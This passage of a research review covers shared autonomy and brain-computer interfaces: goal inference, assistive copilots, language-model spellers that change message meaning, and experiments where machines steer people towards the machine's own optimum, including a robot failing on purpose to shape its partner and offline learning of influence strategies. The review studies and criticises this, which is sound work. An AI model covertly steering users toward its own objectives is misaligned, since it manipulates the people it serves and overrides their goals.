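There is little sign that conforming to a decoder damages other abilities. One of Ganguly and Carmena's monkeys stayed skilled with two decoders at once. Rajeswaran checked recordings of arm movements by one of the monkeys with adaptive decoders and found that information had not become concentrated in fewer units, so the change seems to have been confined to the interface. Conforming also benefits the user, because clearer signals make control more reliable.

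The comparison with a keyboard is weaker when the decoder keeps learning. A keyboard does not change when a typist favours certain keys, but an adaptive decoder trains on the signals its user produces, and the user tends to produce the signals it already decodes well. Signals the user has stopped producing disappear from the training data, so the user and decoder can settle on a combination that works and never find a better one.

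Researchers could check for this with a recording like De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi's calibration, in which people moved freely with no target and no cursor to control. Repeating it every few months could show whether a long-term user still produces the full range of signals or has narrowed it to the ones the decoder reads.

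## How does shared autonomy guess a person's goal, and how do people respond?

In shared autonomy, the machine supplies part of the movement, so it needs an estimate of what the user wants to do, which a decoder that only translates signals into movement can work without. Most systems infer the goal from the movements the user is already making. Many tasks have a continuous range of possible goals, such as every spot on a table where a cup could stand, and constantly asking users for instructions gets in the way of the work.

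### From a joystick push to a probability

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes a widely used method in which the system assigns a probability to each possible goal. The method assumes that people move fairly efficiently, so if a user's input would be a sensible way to reach a cup, the system raises the probability that the cup is the goal.

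Let V_g(x) be the lowest cost of reaching goal g from position x. Let Q_g(x, u) be the cost of making the input u first and then continuing as well as possible. The difference between them is what the input u wastes if g is the goal. The system treats such an input as

exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u))

times as likely as an input that wastes nothing. It multiplies each goal's probability by this number and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

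Suppose a robot hand is at (0, 0), a cup at (−3, 4) and a bowl at (3, 4), in centimetres, so both objects are 5 centimetres away. The hand moves 1 centimetre per time step, and each time step carries a penalty of 1. The user pushes straight towards the cup for one step. If the cup is the goal, this wastes nothing. If the bowl is the goal, the push brings the hand only 0.18 centimetres closer, to 4.82 centimetres, and wastes 0.82 of the step. The push is therefore exp(−0.82) = 0.44 times as likely if the user wants the bowl as if they want the cup. If both objects started at 50%, the cup's probability is now 1/1.44, or 69%.

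### Two ways to help

Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa set out policy blending in 2013. The robot picks the most probable goal, plans its own movement a towards it, and executes a mixture:

y = αu + (1 − α)a

The number α is the user's share, and it falls as the system becomes more confident. Many older forms of assistance are special cases, including robots that take over completely once their confidence passes a threshold.

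Hindsight optimisation doesn't choose a single goal. It looks for the movement a with the lowest expected cost over all of them:

Σ p(g) Q_g(x, u, a)

The name refers to the simplifying assumption that the computer will learn the user's goal at the next moment. The computer calculates the cost for each goal under this assumption because finding the best movement under uncertainty is intractable. In the example, it averages the movements towards the two objects, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the result to the user's own movement.

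Here is what each method would contribute if the robot watched zero, one, two or three pushes towards the cup before it began to help. For blending, the robot's share is the difference between the two probabilities.

| Pushes so far | Probability of the cup | Robot's share with blending | Robot's movement with hindsight optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 0.80 cm forward |
| 1 | 69% | 39% | 0.76 cm forward, 0.19 cm left |
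| 2 | 86% | 73% | 0.76 cm forward, 0.40 cm left |
| 3 | 96% | 91% | 0.78 cm forward, 0.53 cm left |

Both objects lie ahead of the hand, so hindsight optimisation moves the hand forward before the user has done anything. If the hand were exactly between the objects, the movements toward each would cancel and the robot would have to wait.

Another weakness of blending is that nothing checks whether the combined movement is safe. If the user steers left around a vase and the robot steers right, each plan is safe but their average hits the vase. Hindsight optimisation can avoid this because it chooses the robot's movement in response to the user's, but only if its cost function penalises collisions, which it did not in these experiments.

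Once the robot helps, the hand's position also reflects the robot's actions. Suppose the user pushes once towards the cup and lets go, and the robot carries the hand another 2 centimetres in the same direction. A system that inferred the goal from the hand's path would count the robot's movement as evidence and raise the probability that the user wants the cup from 69% to 96%. Javdani and colleagues count only the user's inputs, so the probability stays at 69%.

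### Faster, but not always preferred

Ten people, all experienced with robots, tried both blending and hindsight optimisation while using joysticks to make a robot arm grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. With hindsight optimisation, they finished significantly faster and moved the joysticks less. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimisation), their average preference was 2.9, which was not significantly different from the neutral 4. However, they felt significantly more in control with blending. One complained that the faster system seemed to have "a mind of its own", and another said they had disliked it at first but came to prefer it slightly.

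In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) tested a harder task. Twenty-two able-bodied people used a commercial assistive arm to spear one of three bites of food with a fork. The joystick controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time, so people had to keep switching modes. Each participant made five attempts with each of four methods: no assistance, blending, hindsight optimisation and full autonomy. Participants first named the bite they wanted, except with full autonomy, where the robot chose.

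People succeeded more often and finished faster with hindsight optimisation than with blending or no assistance, and eight of them never switched modes while using it. Blending was not significantly faster or more successful than no assistance. Its predictor was too uncertain to help 69% of the time, and the hardest part of the task, turning the fork to point down, came at the start. Every bite required that turn, so hindsight optimisation could help with it before the goal was clear.

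This time people ranked hindsight optimisation above blending. They still felt less in control with each increase in automation, and on average they ranked no assistance above both blending and full autonomy, though not significantly. Full autonomy was the fastest method, but one participant objected that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

Preferences may have differed between the two studies because the tasks differed in difficulty, and people seem more willing to give up control when a task is hard. But the participants and the robots differed too. Javdani and colleagues also cite a study in which people with spinal cord injuries preferred to keep more control of an assistive arm. Assistance didn't save time in that study, so it is still unclear how much control such users would give up for speed.

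### People do not act as if they were alone

The goal inference assumes that the person would have given the same inputs without help. Javdani and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, but their own recordings contradict it.

In the feeding study, many people gave little input until the robot had turned the fork and brought it near all the bites, then steered to the one they wanted. Rehabilitation robotics researchers call this slacking, but here it is an efficient way to use the device.

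However, the model can infer the wrong goal when the user waits. When the hand is close to an object, the model assigns a smaller penalty to each time step if that object is the goal. Suppose that near the cup, the penalty per time step is 0.5 if the user wants the cup and 1 if they want the bowl. Each time step without input then makes the cup exp(0.5) = 1.65 times as likely relative to the bowl, and after four steps the cup's probability has risen from 50% to 88%. The robot may have moved the hand there itself, so its own movements can still affect its inference even when it counts only the user's inputs as evidence. This follows from the equations, but the studies did not measure how often it happened.

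In the grasping study, people who preferred blending often pushed against the robot's movements under hindsight optimisation. For one of them, the researchers calculated how the robot would have moved had it known the goal, and the person's pushes opposed those movements too. This person therefore disagreed with the robot about the route, which a better guess about the goal would not fix. In the feeding study, the camera sometimes slightly misjudged a bite's position, and the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the user tried to correct it.

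A push against the robot can also count as evidence for the wrong goal. If someone wants the cup but needs to approach it from the right, where the handle is, they will push right, and the system will raise the probability that they want the bowl.

**Exaggerating.** In the earlier example, a push straight at the cup raised its probability to 69%. A push directly to the left is a poor route to the cup, but raises its probability to 77% because it takes the hand away from the bowl. A user who notices this has a reason to exaggerate, especially if the robot is already supplying the forward movement. One participant in the grasping study never pushed along the axis on which the robot was already moving towards all the objects, and used the joystick only to correct the robot's choice of object. Neither study tested whether people exaggerate on purpose to signal a goal. In the reverse case, there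 is evidence that people can predict a robot's goal sooner if it exaggerates its movements.

With all three habits, a person's inputs no longer match the unassisted movement that the model assumes. Some later models account for users adapting to the robot, but they are hard to compute for continuous movements. A robot that can predict how people will adapt could also try to change their goals.

The problem is smaller when the person and the robot move separately. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues had participants tie ribbons around boxes while a robot stamped the boxes. The robot used the same kind of inference to avoid the box the person was going for, and with hindsight optimisation people spent less time idle or colliding with the robot. The robot observed the person's hand directly, so its own movements were never mixed into the evidence about the person's goal, though people could still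 change their plans to suit the robot.

### Brain-controlled arms with built-in help

People who control a robot arm through an implant have more to gain from assistance, because their commands are noisy and cover few directions. In *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015), Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues tested policy blending with two people with tetraplegia. One had used an implant for two and a half years and the other for two months. Each controlled the robot hand's movement in three dimensions and the opening and closing of its fingers.

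A camera located the objects, and the computer looked up suitable grasps in a library. The system helped more as the hand moved towards an object through a cone-shaped region that led to a safe grasp. Near the object, it shaped the fingers and ignored signals to close the hand too early. It then held on until the user gave a strong signal to let go. The user always kept a minimum share of control, which the researchers could adjust for each person. If the user's command differed greatly from the robot's plan, the user's share rose so that they could break away.

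The main test was to lift a block or ball and place it on a raised surface within two minutes. With nearly all the help switched off, neither person completed any of their 15 trials. With help, the first completed 13 of 15 and the second 8 of 15. The researchers did not tell them which mode was active, but both rated the task as much less difficult with help (2.4 against 8.8 out of 10 for the first person, and 3.2 against 7.8 for the second).

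In another task, the first participant moved a block across the table as many times as possible in two minutes. The first session was inconclusive because the participant's movements sometimes blocked the camera. For the second session, the researchers changed how the hand released objects and told the participant to wait until the camera could see the block. The participant then averaged 5.5 transfers with help and 0.5 without it. Part of the improvement may have come from the participant learning to accommodate the assistant.

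The second participant also had to grasp whichever of two blocks the experimenter named. The participant succeeded in 32 of 36 trials, and the system guessed the wrong block only once. The system used the hand's path to infer the goal, which leaves it open to the feedback problem described above, but it gave most of its help only when the hand was already close to an object.

*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), by Jonathan Kao's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, applied the idea to EEG. Three healthy people and one with a spinal cord injury each completed five sessions. The injured participant gave commands by attempting leg movements. A neural network and a Kalman filter decoded the signals, and the decoder adapted during use. For cursor control, the copilot was a second neural network trained by reinforcement learning, a form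 of trial and error. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the copilot multiplied the rate of reaching targets by 2.1 in the healthy participants and by 3.9 in the paralysed one.

For a robot arm, the copilot used a camera to find blocks and marked targets, and picked up or put down a block whenever the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of one. Without it, participants had to hover in place. These are the trials in which they moved one block to the right target:

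| Participant | Without the copilot | With the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Healthy, first | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Healthy, second | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Healthy, third | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The review's 93% success rate for the paralysed participant comes from a different task, in which the participant moved four blocks in a set order and could correct a misplaced block later. In the single-block task, one wrong placement ended the trial. In four of the seven attempts at the four-block task, the copilot also checked which block or target the user's movement best matched. That check led to three errors, and a rule based on distance alone replaced it.

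The researchers also tested two other people with spinal cord injuries but stopped after one day, because their attempted leg movements did not change the EEG enough. The copilot's gains therefore come from one paralysed person whose signals were already readable, and do not show whether a copilot could help people without such signals.

### Language models that finish the sentence

Text interfaces also have copilots. In the implanted typing system described by Mass General Brigham, people type by attempting the finger movements that correspond to letters on a displayed keyboard, and a language model then processes the result. The trial had two participants, one with ALS and one with a spinal cord injury. Meunier, Žák and colleagues (2024) go further in *A Conversational Brain-Artificial Intelligence Interface*, where the user supplies only a high-level intention and a pre-trained AI agent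 works out the details. They hope this will make interfaces accessible to people with cognitive impairments.

ChatBCI-Assist, a P300 speller from Rutgers University, lets people enter a whole phrase with a single choice. It flashes rows and columns of options on a screen, including phrases suggested by a language model. About 300 milliseconds after the option a person is attending to flashes, a distinctive response appears in the EEG, and the computer uses it to work out the choice. Łysoń (2026), in *Pisanie myślami przyspieszyło bez operacji. Naukowcy pokazali potencjał AI*, reports that ten healthy participants averaged 19.7 characters per minute when copying sentences exactly and 30.7 when they only had to preserve the meaning, nearly three times the speed with ordinary word suggestions. He points out that the users' choices did not speed up in proportion.

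A speller usually combines the two sources by multiplying probabilities. Suppose a user has typed "th", and e is nine times as likely as r according to the language model, while r is 1.5 times as likely as e according to the brain signals. The combined odds are 9/1.5, or 6 to 1 in favour of e, which gives e a probability of 86%. The language model has then corrected an error if the user was spelling "then", but caused one if the user was spelling "three". If the brain signals were clearer and made r 99 times as likely as e, r would have a probability of 92%. The language model therefore has the most influence when the user's signals are weakest.

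Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues measured the language model's influence in a 2026 preprint, according to Yesil Science's *AI corrects brain computer interface spelling errors* (2026). They re-decoded 3,373 P300 selections from 47 people with ALS, using 25 language models of very different sizes. On average, the language model accounted for 8.6% of the change in the system's probabilities, and the brain signals for the rest. The median was only 2.9%, so the language model's influence was concentrated in a minority of selections. In 4.4% of selections, or about one in a 25-character message, the system produced the right character when decoding the brain signals alone would have given the wrong one.

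Those figures are for letter-by-letter spelling, in which the user supplies evidence for every character. They do not apply to phrase suggestions or systems that rewrite whole sentences. They also come from old recordings, so the users could not react to the new language models.

Rewriting carries a different risk, which is that the model changes the meaning of the message. A second preprint from the same group tested 20 open-weight models on messages with simulated typing errors, using vocabulary from phrases that people with ALS store for later use. According to Yesil Science's *AI changes the meaning of brain signals* (2026), the share of corrections that changed the meaning rose from 2.2% with no errors to 60.3% when 40% of characters were wrong. Once 20–30% of characters were wrong, the models introduced fluent errors more often than they repaired messages. The models' confidence was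 also unreliable, since 28.4% of the outputs rated at least 90% confident did not match the original message.

A fluent error is worse than a typo because it is harder to notice. A reader can guess that "dont cal Ann" means "Don't call Ann", but has no reason to question "Do call Ann". The user may see the mistake, but has to correct it through the same noisy signals that caused it. Rules that made the models edit cautiously or decline to answer helped, but the best of them still changed the meaning of 18% of messages. No users took part in the benchmark, so it does not show how many of these errors people would catch.

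### Separating the user's contribution from the machine's

Switching the assistance off can give a misleading measure of how much it contributed. Muelling's first participant completed 13 of 15 trials with help and none without it. Subtraction would credit the machine with all 13, although it could not have known which object the person wanted without their commands. When a result needs both the person and the machine, no percentage divides the credit fairly.

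We can instead measure separately who chose the goal and who carried out the movement. In the two-block task, the experimenter named the block, so the system could learn the answer only from the user. It chose the wrong block only once in 36 trials, whereas random guessing would have been wrong about half the time. By the information measure from the earlier sections, the user's commands conveyed about 0.8 of the 1 bit needed to choose between two blocks. The robot contributed most of the finger control. In the feeding study, full autonomy carried out the whole movement but did not supply the choice of bite, so it could efficiently pick up the wrong one.

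The amount of movement the user and the robot each supply is a poor measure of their contributions. Under hindsight optimisation, the robot supplied most of the movement early in a feeding trial, when every bite required the same turn of the fork. The user supplied more near the end, when a small push determined which bite they got.

Researchers can test text the same way, by assigning sentences at random and including some that the language model rates as improbable, such as ones with unusual names or surprising requests. If accuracy stays high on these, the information must have come from the user. Researchers can also score the text without the language model, and report how often the model repaired a message and how often it altered a correct one. Łysoń's figures for exact copying and for preserving the meaning should stay separate, because the model can choose the words when only the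 meaning has to be preserved.

Tests without assistance still matter because they show what a person could do if the assistant failed, but the result depends on when the test takes place. Someone who has learned to wait for the robot will do badly when help disappears without warning, but may do much better after an hour of practice without it. Researchers would need to test at both points to tell lost skill from a strategy that suited the assistant.

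Even control credited to the brain could come partly from the eyes. People look at the target they are steering towards, and EEG electrodes pick up the electrical signals from eye movements, so a decoder could learn to follow these instead of attempted movements. Kao's group guarded against this during calibration by placing each instruction, such as "Left Leg", at a random position on the screen, so that where people looked was unrelated to the movement they were attempting. The group also found that the trained network's internal signals did not reliably predict the target's position.

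## Can a machine steer the person it is learning from?

Most shared-autonomy systems try to infer the user's goal and then help achieve it. But users can choose badly, for instance by gripping an object where it will slip or stacking a heavy item on a fragile one. A robot with better information could try to change the user's mind. The robot arm in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) does this when its user seems likely to go along.

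### Estimating how willing a user is to switch

The robot uses the bounded-memory adaptation model, which borrows from economics the idea that people base decisions on recent events because they cannot recall and weigh everything. In the model, the user has a goal and infers from the robot's last few actions which goal it is moving towards. If the two goals differ, the user switches to the robot's goal with probability s and otherwise keeps their own. Nikolaidis and colleagues call s the user's adaptability.

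The robot starts with equal probabilities for five values of s (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and updates them from the joystick input. Suppose it moves visibly towards the right-hand bottle while the user is steering towards the left-hand one. The user switches to the right-hand bottle with probability s and keeps pushing left with probability 1 − s. If the user keeps pushing left, the robot multiplies its five probabilities by 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, then rescales them to sum to 1. Its mean estimate of s falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and a second refusal lowers it to 0.17. If the user had switched the first time, the estimate would have risen to 0.75.

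The joystick in this system only informs the robot and does not move the arm directly, so a robot that maximised its task reward alone would ignore the user. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore added a penalty for every step on which the robot seems to be pursuing a different goal from the user's. They gave the better goal 11 points and the other 10, and set the penalty for a step of open disagreement at 0.32. Three such penalties add up to 0.96, just under the one point to be gained, and four add up to 1.28. Persisting is therefore worthwhile for the robot when the user has s = 0.5 and takes two steps on average to switch, but it soon stops being worthwhile with a user who never switches.

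Moving straight ahead, between the bottles, incurs only about half the penalty because the user can't tell which bottle the robot is heading for. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes the robot opening with this move to find out whether the user will follow. An unintended effect in simulations was that even users with an adaptability of zero occasionally ended up at the robot's preferred goal, because by the time the robot had identified them as stubborn, it was already close to that goal and carried on.

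### Two bottles and three robots

Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues tested the robot with 51 people, who used a joystick to clear two bottles from a table. Each person first said which bottle they wanted the robot to take first, and the researchers then designated the other bottle as the better choice. Everyone did the task three times with one of three robots:

- The fixed robot always went to the other bottle, whatever the user did.
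- The following robot inferred which bottle the user wanted and helped with that one.
- The mutually adapting robot used the model to decide whether to persist or give way.

With the robot that followed their lead, 15 of 17 people steered to the bottle they had originally chosen in all three trials. With the mutually adapting robot, 12 of 16 people steered to the other bottle at least once, and 9 of 16 did so in the last trial. Only one of the people who switched gave a reason unrelated to the robot's behaviour.

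People trusted the mutually adapting robot more than the fixed one, rating it 3.94 out of 5 on average. They did not trust it significantly less than the robot that followed the person, but groups of 16 and 17 people are too small to show that the two were equally trusted.

The researchers chose which bottle earned the extra point, and nothing about the bottles themselves made that one better for the participant. The gain in performance therefore measures how often people gave way to the robot, and they might have done so just as often if the robot had been wrong. The model also counts every change of direction as adaptability, so it cannot distinguish someone who was persuaded from someone who was tired of resisting.

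The same research group found similar gains, with comparable trust, when a person and a robot carried a table together. It also modeled how people's view of what works changes as they watch the robot. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* describes how a robot can use such a model to decide when to reveal its capabilities, including by failing on purpose. For example, a robot that cannot lift a full bottle might let one slip early so that its partner learns to take the full ones.

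### A game against a hidden machine

Nikolaidis's robot needs a model of how people change their minds. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden showed in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025) that a machine can steer people without such a model.

They ran three experiments online, each with 20 different people. Participants moved a cursor left or right across a browser window, which set a number h between −1 and 1. Meanwhile the machine chose a number m, which they never saw. A bar on the screen showed the participant's cost, and the instruction was to keep it as small as possible. The costs were

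person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

The person's cost is zero only when h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine's only when both numbers are 0. Each side controls one number, so neither can reach its own optimum alone. Where they end up depends on how each responds to the other, and game theory has names for the possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What it means | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
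|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Neither side can do better by changing its own action alone | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg equilibrium | The person picks the best action given how the machine will respond to it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations equilibrium | Each side correctly predicts how the other responds, and does its best given that | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
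| Reverse Stackelberg equilibrium | The machine commits to a rule for responding, chosen so that the person's best action suits the machine | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

A reverse Stackelberg machine uses the same method as a shop that offers a discount for buying three items. The shop sets how the price depends on what the customer buys, but the customer still chooses what to buy.

**Slow and fast learning.** In the first experiment, the machine adjusted m 60 times a second by moving down the slope of its own cost:

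m_new = m − α(m − h)

Each update moves m a fraction α of the way towards h. Participants had two 40-second trials at each of seven learning rates, from 0 to 1, in random order.

Suppose the cursor and the machine's action m are both at −0.2, and the person tries moving to 0.2. If the machine stays where it is, the person's cost rises from 0.144 to 0.224, and they will go back. If the machine copies the move at once, their cost falls to 0.080, and they will stay. A fast machine makes the person the leader, even though they can't see that it is following them. As predicted, participants' actions were close to the Nash equilibrium at the machine's slowest learning rate and close to the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium at its fastest. Fast learning helps the person in this game, and the machine's predicted cost is the same at both equilibria.

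The result at the slowest learning rate is less impressive than it sounds because the machine did not learn at a rate of 0. The researchers had fixed it at its Nash action, so participants only had to find the best reply to a constant action.

In the cooperative user-decoder game, learning rates affect whether the user and decoder converge but not where the equilibria are. Chasnov and colleagues point out that this would also have been true here if people had followed the slope of their own cost as though m were constant. Instead, people seem to have judged each position by the bar's eventual height.

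**Predicting the person's response.** In the second experiment, the machine followed a rule, m = Lh, during each 20-second trial, starting with L = 1. Trials came in pairs, and in one trial of each pair the machine added a small constant to its action. The person moved slightly in response. Dividing the change in h by the change in m gave an estimate R of the person's reaction, which in theory is −0.2 at the start. The machine then chose the rule that would minimise its own cost if the person always reacted like that:

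L_new = (1 − 2R)/(1 − R)

With R = −0.2, L rises to 1.17. The person reacts differently to the new rule, so the machine measured R again. Over ten rounds, L should approach 1.35, its value at the consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. The slopes of both sides' responses ended up close to the predicted values, although the actions fell slightly short of the predictions.

The machine did worse when it predicted the person's reaction. In theory, its cost rises from 0.020 to 0.043, while the person's falls from 0.080 to 0.060. The machine updates its rule as if the person's reaction were fixed, but that reaction changes whenever the rule does.

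In the third experiment, the machine adjusted its rule, m = Lh, without trying to predict the person. It used one value of L in one trial and a slightly different value in the next, compared its cost in the two, and moved L in the direction that lowered the cost.

The person's cost has two terms that pull the cursor to one side, (2/15)h and −(22/75)m. Under the rule, their sum is (2/15 − 22L/75)h. When L = 1, this is −0.16h, which rewards moving right, and the person's best position is 0.2. As L falls, the pull gets weaker, and at L = 5/11 the two terms cancel. The person's cost is then lowest, at 0.096, with the cursor in the middle, and moving 0.2 in either direction raises it to 0.112. The rule also gives m = 0 when h = 0, and the machine is then at its optimum.

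After ten rounds, the participants' actions and the machine's costs did not differ significantly from this prediction. The p-values were only 0.06 to 0.07, though, so there may have been a small systematic gap. The machine needed only the cursor's position, which it used to apply its rule, and its own cost in each trial. It never estimated what the person was trying to achieve.

This raises the person's predicted cost by a fifth, from 0.080 at the start of the experiment to 0.096, which is still well below the 0.144 they would have at the Nash equilibrium. They can't tell from the bar that a cost of zero was possible, because any move they can try makes it taller.

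Chasnov and colleagues repeated the third experiment with a different starting rule and with nine different optima for the machine, and people's actions moved to the machine's optimum each time. All three experiments also gave the predicted results with cost functions of a different mathematical form. Afterwards, 120 people rated their own performance from −10 (perfect) to 10 (failure), with a median of −6. Few thought they had done badly, but the ratings pool all three experiments, so they do not show how people felt about being steered in the third.

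### When more information makes people worse off

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison of slow and fast learning with two-dimensional actions. In one version, the person moved a cursor around the screen to keep a circle small, while the machine also chose two numbers. Again, slow learning led towards the Nash equilibrium and fast learning towards the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, where the participants' costs were lower.

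They then showed another 30 people a grid of 49 shaded dots around the cursor instead of a circle showing only the current cost. Each dot showed what the cost would be at that position. This extra information moved the outcomes back towards the Nash equilibrium, which was worse for the participants.

The reason is probably that the grid showed costs for the machine's current action, and a fast machine changes its action in response to the person's. In Chasnov's game, for example, the person's cost is 0.080 when h and m are both 0.2. A grid would show a cost of 0.058 at h = 0.1, so the person moves there. The machine follows to 0.1, and the cost becomes 0.084. The grid now shows a lower cost at a smaller h, and every step that looks like an improvement brings the person closer to the Nash equilibrium. People who saw only the current cost avoided this mistake because they learned what each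 move led to after the machine had responded.

A display can therefore be accurate about the present and still mislead the user about the consequences of an action. To help in this game, it would have to show how the machine will respond.

### The same technique in the person's favour

A machine can also vary its responses to find out what the person wants. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) tests an algorithm in a game where the person chooses a number h and the machine chooses a number m. Both sides have the same cost, ½h² + ½m², but only the person can see it. The machine has to find the best outcome, which is 0 for both numbers.

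Suppose the machine first guesses that the best pair is h = 0.4 and m = 0.5. Each round has two trials:

1. The machine holds m at 0.5. The person finds that the cost is lowest at h = 0, so the machine's new guess for h is 0.
2. The machine lets its action move with the person's, using m = (h − 0.4) + 0.5. The person can now move both numbers at once, and the cost is lowest when h = −0.05 and m = 0.05. The machine's new guess for m is 0.05.

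The remaining error halves in each later round. The second trial works because the person can drag the machine's action along and leave it closer to what they want.

In experiments with 140 people, including versions with two-dimensional actions, the machine's guesses moved steadily to the person's optimum within ten rounds. Isa and colleagues suggest using the method for exoskeletons, where the person might be minimizing the energy they spend on walking, which is hard to measure.

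This algorithm and the one that steered people to the machine's optimum both change how the machine responds and measure the result, so a user would find it hard to tell from the trials which one was running. But this algorithm then moves the machine's guess to where the person left it, while the steering algorithm keeps whichever rule lowered the machine's own cost.

### Learning influence from recordings

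Chasnov's machine had to experiment on each person for 20 trials. A machine could avoid this by learning from recordings of other people. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) applied offline reinforcement learning to recordings of people working with other people. In this method, a program learns from existing data which actions lead to good results, without trying any out during training.

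The method can join pieces of behaviour from different recordings. Suppose that in one recording, a cook picks up a plate that someone put down next to them. In another, a cook who is already holding a plate serves the soup. Nobody in either recording was trying to influence anyone, but a program can learn from the two together that putting a plate beside a person may lead them to serve the soup.

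Hong and colleagues found that existing methods could work out strategies of influence that were absent from the training data. In different cases, the recorded people had been doing another task, had not tried to influence each other, or had not thought of a strategy that worked. Removing examples of manipulation from a dataset would therefore not reliably prevent a system from learning to influence people, because it could combine behaviors recorded during ordinary cooperation.

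### How far the experiments reach

The steering in Chasnov's third experiment worked under unusually favourable conditions, because the machine and the person each chose only one number, leaving a single slope, L, to adjust. With more numbers, there are more slopes to test. Isa and colleagues tested each slope in its own trial and added one trial for comparison, so they needed two trials per round when each side had one number and five when each had two. A muscle interface with 64 channels and a two-dimensional cursor has 128 slopes. At 20 seconds per trial, one round would take 43 minutes and ten would take more than seven hours. Testing many slopes at once would be faster but noisier. Isa (2024) reports that the slow-and-fast pattern persists in simulations with 64 inputs for a simulated person and 128 for the machine, but those simulations did not test steering to the machine's optimum.

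The researchers also assigned the participants' goal. People told to keep a bar small have no reason to want anything else, and the bar immediately shows how well they are doing. Users of assistive devices have several aims that no display combines into one score, and they may value being in control for its own sake, as Javdani's participants did. Their responses to a change in the machine's rule are harder to predict, and they may find it harder to notice that they have ended up with something they didn't want.

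Participants could not see what the machine was doing. The bottle experiment gives some idea of what changes when they can. Everyone could watch the robot arm move, and the researchers had warned users of the mutually adapting robot that it might not follow their inputs. Twelve of the 16 people gave way at least once, but 7 were steering to their own bottle in the last trial. Seeing the machine and being able to resist it evidently helps some people keep their own goal.

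Finally, each of Chasnov's experiments lasted only 10 to 14 minutes. With more practice, people might work out that the machine was responding to them and start choosing their actions to influence its rule. The machine could then take that into account, and so on indefinitely. Chasnov and colleagues did not observe this, and suggest that the limited computing resources of both people and machines may prevent it. Over weeks of use, people might instead get used to the outcome the machine prefers, but neither possibility has been tested.

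Some of these limits also work against the person they protect. A device in use all day has time to change its rule slowly, and its user would be unlikely to connect a gradual change in their own behaviour with the device.

### When steering is the purpose

In rehabilitation, changing what the person does is the point of the treatment. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a robot that can adjust how much its user contributes. The user wears a wrist exoskeleton that carries a one-kilogram load and moves the wrist to follow a target on a screen. From the last quarter of a second of movement, the robot estimates how much weight the person gives to accuracy compared with effort. It then calculates the Nash equilibrium for the next 1.5 seconds and applies its own share of the force. The robot's cost includes

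(1.5 − λ)u_r² + (0.5 + λ)u_h²

where u_r is the robot's force, u_h the person's, and λ a setting between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the robot's own effort counts three times as much as the person's, and at λ = 1 the reverse is true.

Twenty healthy adults tried four values of λ in random order. As λ rose, participants supplied less force and the robot supplied more, while position error stayed about the same. Participants and the robot coordinated best at the middle values. At values below 1, people who contributed more than average at one value also tended to do so at the others. These individual differences disappeared at λ = 1, where everyone became more passive.

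At higher values of λ, the robot also estimated that people cared less about accuracy. Their task and instructions were the same throughout, so a more likely explanation is that they left the accuracy to the robot.

A therapist could start with a high λ to show the patient the movement, then lower it as the patient improves. This is plausible because people recovering from a stroke did more of the work when Pneu-WREX reduced its force. But all 30 people who used the study's exoskeleton were healthy, the device moved only one joint, and the robot was given the target's path in advance. It is still unknown whether the method can help patients recover more movement.

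Steering is easiest to justify when the person has agreed to its aim. A patient who wants to use their arm again can accept a robot that makes today's exercise harder, and can see it withdrawing help. The bottle robot is harder to justify. Most users would probably be glad to be redirected if the bottle they chose really were too heavy for the gripper, but the robot does not ask them. Chasnov's third experiment had no such justification, because the optimum served only the machine's objective. Chasnov and colleagues write that the same algorithms could help people with impaired movement, and that it may be necessary to limit what the algorithms are allowed to do when a machine's goals conflict with people's.

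## What does this record imply for assistants that infer what people want?

A decoder estimates where a person wants to move a cursor. Recommender systems, chatbots and household robots may try to estimate what a person likes or values, usually with the kind of reasoning that shared autonomy uses to guess a goal. They assume the person's choices are roughly sensible and look for the preferences that best explain them. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it infers a goal from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that achieves a given goal.

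Most inverse methods, which infer preferences from behaviour, assume that the person behaves the same way throughout. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what a system can infer from someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a person who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. If the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, the system can learn their best option by predicting that their latest choice is their favourite. But no algorithm is guaranteed to recover how much they value each option, because someone who has settled on thrillers does not reveal whether comedies are a close second.

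The system can recover those values if the person keeps choosing every option, and is more likely to choose an option the better they currently think it is. In both cases, though, the person is discovering preferences that stay the same. If an assistant's suggestions change those preferences, it has no fixed preferences to infer.

### A better model or a changed person

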